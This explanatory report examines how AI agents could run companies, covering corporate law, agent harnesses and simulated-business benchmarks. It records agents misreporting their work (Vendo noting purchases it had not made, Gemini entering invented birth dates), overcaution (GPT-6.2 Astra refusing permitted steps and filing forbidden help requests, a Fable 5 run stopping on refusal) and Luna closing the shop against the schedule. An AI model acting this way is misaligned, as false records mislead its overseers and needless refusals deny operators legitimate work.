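Boards have always delegated authority to executives. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a shareholder challenged the contract of James Donald, the chief executive of DSC Communications. The contract promised him control of the business without unreasonable interference from the board, and it let him leave with a large payment if he concluded in good faith that the directors had broken that promise. The shareholder argued that the board had abdicated its basic duty to direct the company. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the argument and treated an informed decision to delegate as an ordinary business judgement.

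By the same reasoning, a board could let an AI set prices, allocate the budget and choose suppliers. A commitment to always follow the AI would be harder to defend legally. In a 2024 case about a contract that gave a company's founder vetoes over board decisions, the Delaware judge J. Travis Laster wrote that section 141 prevails where market practice conflicts with it. The legislature has since given companies more freedom to make such contracts with their shareholders. The change is more useful to a founder who wants a veto than to a board that wants to bind itself to an AI's decisions, because an AI cannot own shares.

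Some decisions must also go to the full board. Under the Delaware Code, directors can assign much of their work to a committee, but the committee must consist of directors. In companies formed since July 1996, a committee cannot change the bylaws or approve anything the Code requires shareholders to vote on, such as most mergers. An AI can find a merger partner, negotiate the price and write the board papers, but the human directors still have to vote on the merger.

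#### Relying on an AI's advice

Section 141 protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers, employees and board committees, and on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The wording for experts covers "any other person" with the right competence. An AI is not a person or an employee, so a board that relies directly on its advice cannot be sure of this protection. Directors could argue that the AI's report is a company record, or they could have a human officer review and present it. The second option is safer, but only if the officer reviews the report properly.

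*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is the clearest warning to directors who approve a proposal without examining it. The directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railcars, agreed to sell it after a meeting of about two hours. They relied largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had not read the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent, even though the buyer was offering well above the market price. The case would look much the same if the directors had relied on a two-page summary from an AI instead of the chief executive's talk.

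Delaware reacted by letting companies protect their directors from damages for carelessness, and in 2022 it extended part of that protection to senior officers. The protection doesn't cover disloyalty or bad faith, and a director who deliberately stops paying attention may be acting in bad faith.

#### The duty of oversight

Delaware's duty of oversight comes from a 1996 decision about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over improper payments to doctors. As later courts have applied it, directors can be liable if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, or if they consciously ignore the one they have. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a case proceed against the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after a listeria outbreak killed three people. Managers had received warnings about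 contamination, but the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety.

Officers also have this duty. In January 2023, Laster ruled that McDonald's shareholders could bring an oversight claim against the company's former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, whom they accused of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. An officer's duty mostly covers his or her own area, while a chief executive's covers the whole company. At an AI-run firm, a human finance chief who noticed that the AI was hiding debts would have to tell the board.

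A board that approves everything an AI proposes isn't automatically liable, since it may have studied every proposal. Directors risk liability when something goes badly wrong and the records show that nobody could have noticed. Suppose an AI cuts costs at a food company by reducing safety tests, and its monthly reports to the board omit the change. If the directors had no other source of information, they would struggle to show that they had a reporting system at all. They would be in a far better position if factory staff sent warnings straight to the board, the AI had spending limits it could not alter, and an outside auditor reviewed its decisions.

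Shareholders rarely win lawsuits over failures of board oversight. The judge in *Caremark* called these claims possibly the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win, and insurance often pays when companies settle. The legal risk of giving an AI wide authority therefore looks manageable for an attentive board.

A British case dealt with a similar problem, the failure to supervise a human trader. Nick Leeson's hidden trading losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, after senior managers had accepted reports of large profits that they did not understand. In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), the High Court disqualified three of the group's former directors from running companies. It held that directors may delegate, but must still supervise the people they delegate to and know enough about the business to do so. British directors must also exercise independent judgement, which they could hardly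 do if they had promised to accept an AI's every recommendation.

### Structures that leave most decisions to an AI

Several legal structures could give an AI more control than an ordinary chief executive has under an active board.

#### A human nominee as chief executive

The simplest method is to appoint a human chief executive who follows the AI's advice. She can validly sign every document, while the AI can have nearly all of the real authority.

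The nominee, however, has all the duties of the job, even if they hold it in name only. In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), Lillian Pritchard was the largest shareholder and a director of a family firm that arranged reinsurance. Her sons took millions of dollars of clients' money and recorded the payments as loans. She knew almost nothing about the business and never read the accounts. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to recognise a category of "dummy" director with lighter duties, and held her estate liable for more than $10 million. A nominee who signed whatever an AI produced would be taking a similar risk.

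People behind the AI might be liable as well. The *Companies Act 2006* defines a shadow director as a person whose instructions a company's directors are accustomed to follow, and applies directors' general duties to shadow directors as far as possible. An AI can't be a shadow director because it isn't a person, but an owner who wrote its instructions, knowing that the board always obeyed the AI, might be one. The definition excludes people who only give professional advice. It would probably also exclude an ordinary software supplier, because the supplier has no say in what the directors decide.

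#### A limited liability company that must follow software

A limited liability company (LLC) is an American business form whose owners, called members, set most of its rules in an operating agreement. It doesn't need a board. Delaware lets the agreement remove nearly all the duties managers would otherwise owe, but not the basic obligation to deal fairly and in good faith under the agreement.

The members of an LLC could agree that the company will buy, sell, hire and invest as a named AI system directs. They might keep only the power to replace the system or close the company. An AI can't formally be the manager, because Delaware's LLC statute defines a manager as a person. A human or another company would hold that position and carry out the AI's decisions.

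The members normally risk only the money they put in, but a member or manager can still be liable for their own wrongdoing, such as knowingly carrying out an AI's plan to defraud customers. Federal tax law can also make the people who control a company's payments personally liable if they wilfully fail to hand over taxes withheld from employees' wages. An AI that skipped a payroll tax bill to buy more stock could leave the company's human manager with a large debt.

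This structure gives an AI the most control of any that plainly exists in current law. It also suits a subsidiary, because the parent company can be the sole member. The parent's directors would still have to oversee the subsidiary if it mattered to the group.

#### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed going further in a series of articles that began in 2014. A person would create an LLC as its only member, write an operating agreement requiring the company to do whatever a program decided, put assets into the company, and then resign. The company would continue to own property and sign contracts with no human owner or manager, and the program would in effect have the powers of a legal person.

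The main obstacle is that an LLC with no members generally dissolves under state law. In Delaware, it dissolves unless a new member joins, normally within 90 days. Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement can override this rule. He and several co-authors also described a workaround in which two LLCs own each other, so each always has a member.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written widely on AI regulation, objected that Bayern was reading permission into laws whose drafters had never considered such a company. On this view, a court would refuse to allow a company that serves no people, because the statute's purpose is to let people do business together. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software could control a company, but considered this dangerous. He expected criminals to be among the first to use such companies, since the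 company could commit crimes with no human owner to punish.

The founder would remain liable for any wrongdoing in setting up the company, such as releasing a program known to steal. If the company caused harm years later, there might be nobody to sue except the company itself. This structure would also be a poor way to build a large business, because banks, landlords and big customers would have little reason to trust the company, and no investor could own a share of the profits without becoming a member.

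#### Organisations managed by code

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that makes decisions and controls money through programs on a blockchain, a digital ledger that many computers share. Members usually vote with digital tokens. In 2021 Wyoming began allowing DAOs to register as LLCs, including those that are "algorithmically managed". The statute requires that the programs can be updated, so somebody needs a way to change them.

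Most such programs follow fixed rules, such as releasing a payment once a vote has passed, and don't make the decisions a chief executive makes. A DAO could give those decisions to an AI agent, and Wyoming's statute provides unusually clear support for letting software manage a company. Unless a DAO's governing documents say otherwise, its members owe one another only good faith and fair dealing. They have limited liability but can be sued for their own misconduct.

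Registering a DAO can protect its token holders from personal liability. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users of an unregistered DAO sued after hackers stole about $55 million. A federal court in California held that the users had plausibly alleged that holders of the DAO's voting tokens were partners in a general partnership. Partners can be personally liable for all of a partnership's debts, so someone who bought a few tokens could in theory owe far more than the tokens cost.

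| Structure | Human who remains | What that person risks |
|---|---|---|
| Corporation with a nominee chief executive | The nominee and at least one director | Claims for neglect, disloyalty or failed oversight, and prosecution for false certificates if the company reports to the SEC |
| LLC that follows software | Members, and any human manager | The members' investment, and claims over personal wrongdoing or unpaid payroll taxes |
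| Company without members | None after the founder leaves | Claims over the founder's own conduct |
| Registered Wyoming DAO | Members and anyone who can update the programs | The members' investment, and claims over personal wrongdoing |
| Unregistered DAO | Holders of voting tokens | Possibly all of the organisation's debts |

#### Opening a bank account

The company will need a bank account whatever its legal structure. Under US rules in force since 2018, a bank opening an account for a company must generally identify every individual who owns 25% or more of it. The bank must also identify one individual with significant responsibility for controlling or managing the company, such as its chief executive. Nobody at a company run entirely by software fits that description. The company can solve this by naming a person who has the power to stop the AI and who would then have to answer the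 bank's questions about suspicious payments. An AI could hold and move digital currency without a bank, but a company with $1 billion in sales would find it hard to pay wages, rent and taxes that way.

### Laws and bills on AI personhood

No US state treats an AI as a legal person, and a few have passed laws to keep it that way. Idaho banned personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the natural environment in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law prevents government bodies from granting or recognising personhood for a list similar to Idaho's. Courts would probably have reached the same result without these laws. The laws would stop an AI from owning a company or holding an office in its own right, but a human officer could still follow an AI's recommendations.

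The Ohio General Assembly's bill *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities", deny them any form of legal personhood, and forbid anyone to appoint one as an officer, director or manager, or to a similar role. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's official analysis, *H.B. 469*, confirms that the ban covers all three posts. Thad Claggett, the Republican representative who introduced the bill, told News From The States that courts must be able to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

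The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025) lists committee hearings on 21 October and 4 November 2025. Claggett spoke at the first, and supporters from the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI and the company Falcon Forge AI spoke at the second. In April 2026 the Ohio House still showed the bill in committee, with no vote by the full House. The bill will lapse when the session ends on 31 December 2026 unless both chambers pass it first.

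Even if the bill became law, its reach would be limited. US courts normally apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to questions about its directors and officers, so a Delaware corporation with a factory in Ohio would have a good argument that the ban did not apply to it. The bill defines AI very broadly, covering any software that can simulate humanlike "learning or problem solving", but it bans only the appointment of an AI. An Ohio company could therefore comply by removing the AI's title and appointing a human who followed its advice.

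### How the law affects each level of AI control

Whether an AI can merely hold the title of chief executive (level A) depends on the jurisdiction. Germany rules it out for companies with a management board or managing directors. In Delaware, a company can probably use the title for publicity, as long as a human officer does whatever requires legal capacity and nobody misleads investors about who is in charge. Ohio's bill would forbid companies governed by Ohio law from making the appointment.

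Level B, where an AI makes most executive decisions under a human board, is compatible with present law in the US and the UK. The company would need a human for signatures, bank forms and, if it reports to the SEC, certificates. It could call that person president or chief executive and still count as AI-run. Level B is more difficult in Germany because human managers must run the company on their own responsibility. They would need to understand the AI's choices and adopt them as their own, and the more seriously they did that, the less real authority the AI would have.

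At level C, humans do only what the law requires. Corporate directors must inform themselves before they vote, maintain a working system of oversight and refuse proposals they believe would harm the company. A board that did only this could still qualify, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether the law required a rejection or the directors simply preferred it. An LLC fits level C much better because its agreement can remove most of those duties, leaving members little to do except keep the AI running or shut it down. Delaware's LLC law doesn't cap revenue, so a private LLC could pass $1 billion in sales at level C if its owners were willing to let the AI run it without intervening.

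## How an AI agent operates a business

Owners who leave a company to an AI still need a harness to connect it to the business. In September 2026, Andon Labs, the company behind Luna's shop in San Francisco, opened its own system, Pion, to outside users as a research preview with a waiting list. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes the launch post's description of an "agent designed to run any company fully autonomously". Users can hand over an existing business or an idea for a new one, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026).

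Pion, a platform Andon Labs built for its own businesses, gives AI agents email, a phone, banking, a browser and secure computing environments where they can run programs. The agents work on the same business from day to day instead of stopping after one request. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Andon Labs' founders said that their vending machines, shop and café all use basically the same agent. They described their harness for testing models as a simple loop with a set of tools.

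### The working loop

An email, a customer's message, a phone call or a timer can wake the agent. Bengt, an agent in Andon Labs' office, had a task that woke it every half hour.

The harness then gives the model a block of text containing its standing instructions, a list of tools, notes from earlier sessions and any new input. Anthropic's *Project Vend* prints part of the instructions for Claudius, a Claude model that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. According to these instructions, Claudius owned a vending machine, its task was to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The instructions also included the machine's capacity and the hourly price of human labour.

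If the model searches for wholesalers' prices, the harness adds the results to this text. The model might then email the cheapest supplier and save the quote in its notes. When the model has nothing left to do, it stops, and the harness waits for the next event.

In a loop this simple, the model also chooses whether to check a fact before acting on it. In the shop's first phase, Claudius often quoted a low price and an optimistic delivery date without researching either. In the second phase, covered in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), its instructions required it to look up both first. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became more realistic, and Anthropic counted the requirement among its most effective changes.

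### One purchase from start to finish

Luna had to hire painters before its shop could open. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* quotes Andon Labs as saying that Luna found them on the review site Yelp, sent an inquiry, gave instructions by phone, paid after the job and left a review.

For an agent, a job like this is a series of short sessions with long waits between them. The model can stop running after the inquiry goes out and start again when the painters reply. The harness then has to supply the earlier inquiry along with the reply, because otherwise the model has no information about who the painters are or what the job is. The agent must save the price and date agreed in the phone call. Days later, it has to find that record, confirm that the work is finished and send the right amount.

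A human manager could check the work by walking in and looking at the walls, but Luna has to rely on photos or somebody's report. Luna can misread photos. According to an IEEE Spectrum article that Slashdot quotes, it repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it.

### Memory outside the model

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that one run of their simulated vending business covers a year and involves hundreds of millions of tokens. A window of one million tokens would hold less than 1% of that.

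The simplest remedy is to drop the oldest text as new text arrives, as the first version of that simulation did. An agent that works this way will eventually forget a supplier's promise or a customer's complaint. The harness can instead have the model summarise old text before dropping it, though the summary may leave out a detail that matters three months later. A business therefore needs records outside the model that the agent can search. Anthropic gave Claudius note-taking tools at the start, and later added a customer database, reminders and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost.

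The agent can still write something false in its records. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that when about 25 Fortune journalists sent orders to an Andon Labs agent called Vendo, it lost track of several and noted that it had bought items it hadn't. Vendo then bought everything in a rush the night before the event. A false note is worse than forgetting, because the model will read it later and treat the order as done.

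Luna ran into trouble because it kept two sets of records. It had scheduling tools but lost track of them and began managing shifts in its own text files, which became disorganized. It then closed the shop at weekends, explaining that the team needed a break, although the scheduling tool showed staff booked to work. A harness can prevent some of these errors by taking facts directly from their source, such as getting a balance from the bank instead of from the agent's week-old notes.

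Records kept outside the model also let a company replace it without losing the history of the business. Anthropic ran Claudius on three successive versions of Claude. After such a change, the new model has only the information about the company that is in the old one's records.

### Lead agents and sub-agents

A single agent handles many conversations at once poorly. If ten customers write to it about ten orders, it has to switch between them, and their messages get mixed together in its context window. Andon Labs addressed this at Anthropic's shop by running several branches of Claudius in parallel. Each branch handled its own conversation and shared some memory with the others, so customers still seemed to be talking to one shopkeeper.

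Larger operations divide the work by function. Lichtenberg describes a lead agent acting as a "mechanical CEO", with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. The procurement agent can read fifty supplier emails and send the lead agent two lines about the best offer, which leaves room in the lead agent's context window for the rest of the business. But the lead agent then depends on what the sub-agent includes in its summary.

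Agents can also get in each other's way. In Anthropic's shop, Claudius worked under a CEO agent named Seymour Cash. Seymour once told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour would buy it instead. Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't see the message until it had paid. Requiring agents to reserve each purchase on a shared order list before paying would prevent most such conflicts.

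Seymour mainly supervised Claudius, setting sales targets and deciding whether to approve its financial decisions. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects the shop began to make money in spite of its CEO. Both agents ran on the same model, so Seymour had many of Claudius's blind spots. Clothius, an agent that only designed and ordered merchandise, was more useful, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate role.

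This result is a reason to doubt that a company can make an AI chief executive safe by having a copy of it approve the decisions, though one small shop is thin evidence and the founders say newer models divide the work better. Independent monitoring matters more as the number of businesses grows. According to technews, Andon Labs argues that powerful automated monitoring must exist before large numbers of companies run unattended. At the time of the podcast, its founders were still skimming their agents' Slack messages, with occasional help from a model, and thought they were probably missing some things.

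### Where humans still enter

Humans remain involved because the software can't do some of the work, the law requires a person for some steps, and the operator wants some human controls.

| Point of entry | What the human does | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Stocks shelves, paints walls, makes coffee | Technical |
| Broken tools | Repairs a checkout or a faulty connection | Technical |
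| Bank account | Serves as the named person who controls the company | Legal |
| Leases and jobs | Signs for the company, which becomes the tenant or employer | Legal, because an AI cannot be either |
| Other online accounts | Signs up where the agent cannot | Usually chosen, by the website or the agent's operator |
| Terms of service | Accepts them for the business | Mostly chosen, since software can bind a US company to a contract |
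| Identity details | Supplies a real name and birth date | Legal at banks, often the website's choice elsewhere |
| Spending limits | Sets the maximum and releases larger payments | Chosen |
| Approvals | Reviews purchases, prices or hiring | Chosen, apart from votes the law reserves for directors |

An agent can also involve a human because the model itself is cautious. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), three models each started five online businesses on the Pion platform, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra filed 21 requests for human help, although the rules allowed none, and refused to accept websites' terms on a business's behalf. Google's Gemini 4 Neon completed tasks that the other models passed to a human, but it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms. Anthropic's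 Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false date. An AI has no birth date, so an honest agent needs a person to complete such a form. All three models had the same platform and rules, so the differences came from the models.

An AI gives up little authority when a business needs physical work, because it can pay people to do it, as any manager does. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that make all the business decisions for seven vending machines and pay Andon Labs a fee for help with ordering or restocking. At Luna's shop, Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, but Luna chose whom to hire.

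Spending limits and approvals have much more effect on who runs the company. During the second phase of Anthropic's shop, Claudius had no way to pay suppliers, so it had to check with a human before every purchase. Bengt had no spending limit, though staff watched it closely. Accounts conflict on whether Luna needs human approval. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna listed orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that it had approved without a human's prior sign-off. An SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot, wrote that humans still had to "rubber stamp" its decisions. Luna does send large purchases to Andon Labs for approval, so both accounts may be partly right.

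An operator can at any time remove controls that it chose to adopt. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that Skyfall AI, the maker of Steve, planned to buy a small online business and gradually reduce human involvement in running it. An operator can also add AI where it isn't needed. Customers at Luna's shop have to tell Luna by telephone what they are buying, even when a clerk is at the counter. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* explains that Andon Labs wanted people to experience checking out with an AI.

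### What it costs to run the agent

AI companies usually charge for every token a model reads or writes. An agent reads far more than it writes, because the harness sends the accumulated text again at each step. If a session starts with *C* tokens and each step adds *a* more, then *n* steps require the model to read

*nC* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

An agent that starts with 20,000 tokens, adds 1,000 per step and rereads the full text each time will read 245,000 tokens over 10 steps and 6.95 million over 100. Ten times as many steps therefore cost about 28 times as much. Trimming or summarising the text keeps the cost of each step roughly level, so total spending grows in line with the number of steps. Prompt caching also reduces spending, because the AI company stores its processing of unchanged text and charges less when the agent sends that text again. Andon Labs paid much more to run the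 first version of its simulated vending business, which had no caching.

Suppose an agent runs every half hour, takes ten steps each time and reads 50,000 tokens per step. In a 30-day month it reads 720 million tokens. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million, that costs $720, excluding the text the model writes. If 90% of the text it reads is cached at a tenth of the price, the monthly cost falls to about $137. A kiosk that makes $1 of profit on each drink would have to sell 720 drinks a month to pay for the agent's reading without caching, or 137 with it.

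An agent's computing bill depends on how often it runs, regardless of sales. Andon Labs' founders sometimes woke to find that Claudius and Seymour had used up tokens all night sending each other emojis and mystical messages. The 15 businesses in MMM-Bench took in an average of about 72 cents an hour each, less than the imaginary agent costs without caching. Faisal notes that Andon Labs left computing out of its reported losses and did not publish the cost. At Luna's shop, revenue was far below the cost of tokens, according to the SFGate reporter. An operator can save money by waking the agent only when something happens, or by giving routine messages to a cheaper model.

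These costs matter much less to a large company. Deciding on a price cut takes about as much computing for a thousand shops as for one, though the larger chain will want more analysis first. If a company with $1 billion in revenue ran 1,000 agents at $720 a month each, it would spend $8.6 million a year on them, less than 1% of sales. Even at ten times that price, the agents would cost under 9% of sales. A software firm could easily afford that, but a supermarket chain with thin margins could not.

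## Tests in simulated companies

A company can afford to run an AI chief executive long before it has reason to trust the AI's decisions. Researchers usually test those decisions in simulated companies, where an agent can go bankrupt without anyone losing real money. No human approves the agent's purchases or rewrites its plans, so the result depends only on the agent, its harness and the design of the simulated market.

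### A software company with $1 million in cash

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests agents by having them run NovaMind, an imaginary company that sells software subscriptions. NovaMind starts with no customers and $1 million. The agent manages it for 500 simulated days and is scored on the cash left at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

The agent has 34 tools for jobs such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers. It writes programs that combine these tools and search a company database of 19 tables. It can take any number of steps in each simulated week. At the end of the week, the harness clears the agent's history, keeping only its standing instructions and a file of notes that the agent writes for itself.

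A simplified version of the cash equation is:

*cash tomorrow* = *cash today* + *subscription payments* + *income from ads in the product* − *costs*

NovaMind's costs include servers, customer support, product development, research and advertising. It pays most of them daily, but each subscriber pays once every 30 days, so growth uses up cash before it produces any. In the best run by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the balance fell to about $626,000 by day 30.

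The simulator contains 26 groups of customers. Every customer has a maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality, which rises with the price. Customers subscribe if the product seems good enough for what it costs, and cancel on a later billing day if no plan meets their standard any more. The agent never sees these preferences, so it has to infer them from sign-ups, cancellations, support tickets and complaints on a simulated social network.

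The number of new prospects depends on advertising and word of mouth, multiplied by the company's reputation and several other factors. If outages halve NovaMind's reputation with one group, each dollar of advertising to that group brings in half as many prospects.

The competitor is simply a force that raises the quality customers expect. Some increases follow a preset pattern. Others respond to the agent and equal 20% to 50% of the improvement it has made so far, so a 10-point product improvement could raise expectations by 2 to 5 points. Improvements for one customer group are harder to copy than general ones. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, the test became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

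They tested 16 models three times each and compared them with a fixed rule, a short program that uses no language model.

| Who ran NovaMind | Final cash in best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | $15.76 million | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
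| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |

No other model finished a run with more than the $1 million it started with, and four went bankrupt in every run. Fable 5's best run cost only $265 in model fees.

The score rewards cash on day 500 rather than a lasting business. GPT-5.6 Sol grew quickly, then let its customer count fall to zero by day 420. Claude Opus 4.8 also lost all its customers partway through. This can be sensible when the last day is known, since money spent on winning a customer on day 490 probably won't be recovered by day 500. But a company with no customers has no subscription revenue, so either result would be a failure for a company aiming for $1 billion in sales. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week, so its run is more relevant to that goal.

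Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent could earn at most roughly $2.2 billion. They assumed that every customer group paid the highest price it would accept and never left, which would produce $6.69 billion in subscriptions. They subtracted about $2.16 billion in costs, then multiplied the remainder by 0.49 to allow for slow sales and lost customers. The best agent earned less than 1% of that amount. However, the estimate is a very loose upper limit, because they also assumed that the company starts ten research projects on the first day at a total cost of $9.2 million, when it has only $1 million in the bank.

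Chen and colleagues had published quite different scores in June 2026. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* reported best runs of $47.15 million for Fable 5, $27.8 million for Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5, all above the fixed rule's score. One Fable 5 run stopped because the model refused to continue, and Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests in the other two. The rule scored $15.76 million in both versions, which suggests that the simulated market stayed the same and something about the agents' runs changed. A result that can fall from $21.3 million to $33,000 between versions is a poor basis for a precise forecast. The revised scores also don't include GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model that has done best in two other tests.

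### What losing to a simple rule shows

Under the fixed rule, the company sells three plans at $12, $25 and $55 a month and concentrates on a single customer group. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group, $200 a day on general improvements and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising. It pauses this spending only if cash drops to $100,000. If nobody subscribed, cash would fall to that level in a little over four months, so the company takes a large risk early. Claude Opus 4.7 instead cut spending early to protect its cash, and its best run ended with about $71,000.

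The agents had the tools to follow the same rule. None of them found a better plan and kept to it, which is a real failure, especially because the rule ignores large customers, market research and social media. Much of their analysis seems to have led to changes that left them worse off than steady spending would have.

The comparison is still unfair to the agents in two respects. The rule places its advertising using the simulator's own table of which channel works best for each group, while the agents had to work that out. Chen and colleagues also tried 24 versions of the rule and reported the best one. Every version ran through the same 500 days of chance events that the agents later faced (the same random seed), so the best one may have scored well partly because it happened to suit those events.

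A fairer contest would choose the rule in one set of simulated markets and test it in others. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) came closer by selecting a rule in a separate search across 75 simulated worlds. It then put eight companies in one market for 500 days, each with $500,000 in cash. The companies sell physical products, so their agents must manage stock and factory capacity as well as prices, marketing and research. A company's score is its final cash plus what its leftover stock would fetch, minus its starting value.

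| Who ran the company | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $116,940 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $98,440 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $8,040 |
| Fixed rule | −$47,300 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$114,500 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,360 |

Two Gemini and DeepSeek models and Doubao Seed 1.8 also finished behind the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol lost to the rule in CEO-Bench but comfortably beat this one. Whether an agent beats a simple rule therefore depends heavily on how good the rule is and how its designers found it.

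An agent's loss to a rule also doesn't show that the rule could run a real company. Whoever wrote the rule had to know beforehand which decisions mattered, and the rule cannot respond to anything they left out. An AI chief executive can also use rules. At NovaMind, an agent would probably have done best by finding a good spending plan, writing it as a program and mostly leaving it alone.

### Running a vending machine for a year

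Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests whether an agent can keep a much smaller business going. The agent starts with $500 and one simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and pays $2 a day for the machine. It searches for wholesalers, negotiates by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance after a year, averaged over five runs.

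In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked first with $15,515. Claude Opus 5 followed with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937, but the gap between these two is too small to mean much given how widely their runs varied. Andon Labs found that the best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and bought stock at good prices by bargaining hard or finding better suppliers.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Andon Labs calculated this figure (roughly $206 a day for 302 days) and did not test it with human players. GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter as much. Andon Labs fits a straight line to past results, which puts the rise in the record score at about $822 a month. At that rate, agents would need nearly five more years to reach $63,000. But GPT-6 Astra alone raised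 the record by more than $4,000, so a straight line may predict future scores poorly.

Models that do well at the vending machine don't necessarily do well at the software company. Opus 4.7 turned $500 into nearly $11,000 at the vending machine but lost more than 90% of NovaMind's starting cash. Fable 5 had the best agent run at NovaMind but averaged about $5,700 at the vending machine, well behind GPT-5.6 Sol's $9,619. Chen and colleagues suggest one reason is that a vending business can grow steadily once the agent finds workable products and suppliers, while at NovaMind the agent has to spend heavily for months before it learns whether the spending was wise. Starting a billion-dollar company is more like running NovaMind.

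### Finding out what is hidden

When agents manage a business badly, it is often because they never learn a fact in their own records. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is built around one such fact. An agent runs a simulated start-up for a year with $200,000 and a fixed staff. It chooses contracts from a marketplace and assigns employees to them. Finishing a contract on time brings in money and builds trust with the client, which can cut the work needed on later contracts by up to half. Missing the deadline costs 35% of the advertised fee.

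About a third of the contracts come from dishonest clients, who offer attractive fees and then increase the work until the deadline is almost impossible to meet. The simulator never labels these clients, so the agent must notice whose contracts keep failing.

Suppose every contract advertises $10,000, and a company accepts contracts at random, completing all the honest ones and failing all the dishonest ones. Dishonest clients make up 32% of the market, so the company would average $5,680 per contract (0.68 × $10,000 − 0.32 × $3,500), little more than half the $10,000 it would average with only honest clients. It would also have to pay its staff for the wasted work, and salaries in the simulator rise with every completed contract.

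He et al. had 12 models each run a simulated company for a year. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with the most money, an average of $1.27 million over three runs. GLM-5 finished with $1.21 million at about one-eleventh of the computing cost, and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Seven models ended the year with less money than they started with. Half of the models accepted contracts from dishonest clients more often than they would have by choosing at random.

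Memory explained much of the difference. The harness deletes everything older than the latest 20 turns, apart from a page of notes, and use of those notes was the best predictor of success. In two-thirds of the runs, the agents never wrote down a list of clients to avoid, so they could lose money on a client in March and accept the same client's offer in May, after the evidence had been deleted. The successful agents concentrated on one or two clients early, and the growing trust let them finish more contracts each month. These models are older than the ones in the other tests, and a client database like the one Anthropic gave Claudius could also stop agents from forgetting bad clients.

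Each of NovaMind's customer groups also responds best to one of five advertising channels, which an agent can identify by comparing past spending with sign-ups. An agent that guessed would put 20% of its advertising budget in the right channel. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did better, while Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did worse. The two Claude models also predicted their cash balance four weeks ahead far more accurately than the others. Fable 5 put 88% of its development money into improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20.

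Chen and colleagues also found that the better agents wrote "if" more often in their notes. This is weak evidence of planning, since an agent can write down a contingency and then ignore it.

It can be harder to keep spending on experiments when the early results look bad. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online retailer run by a team of agents that have separate roles and discuss their options before acting. Customers search for products and see a page of free and sponsored listings. Advertising may pay off late because it can improve a product's place in the free listings. Agents with explicit guidance about long-term strategy kept experimenting with advertising despite poor early returns. If a real company's owner had to supply that guidance, she would be doing part of the chief executive's job.

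### Competition and price-fixing

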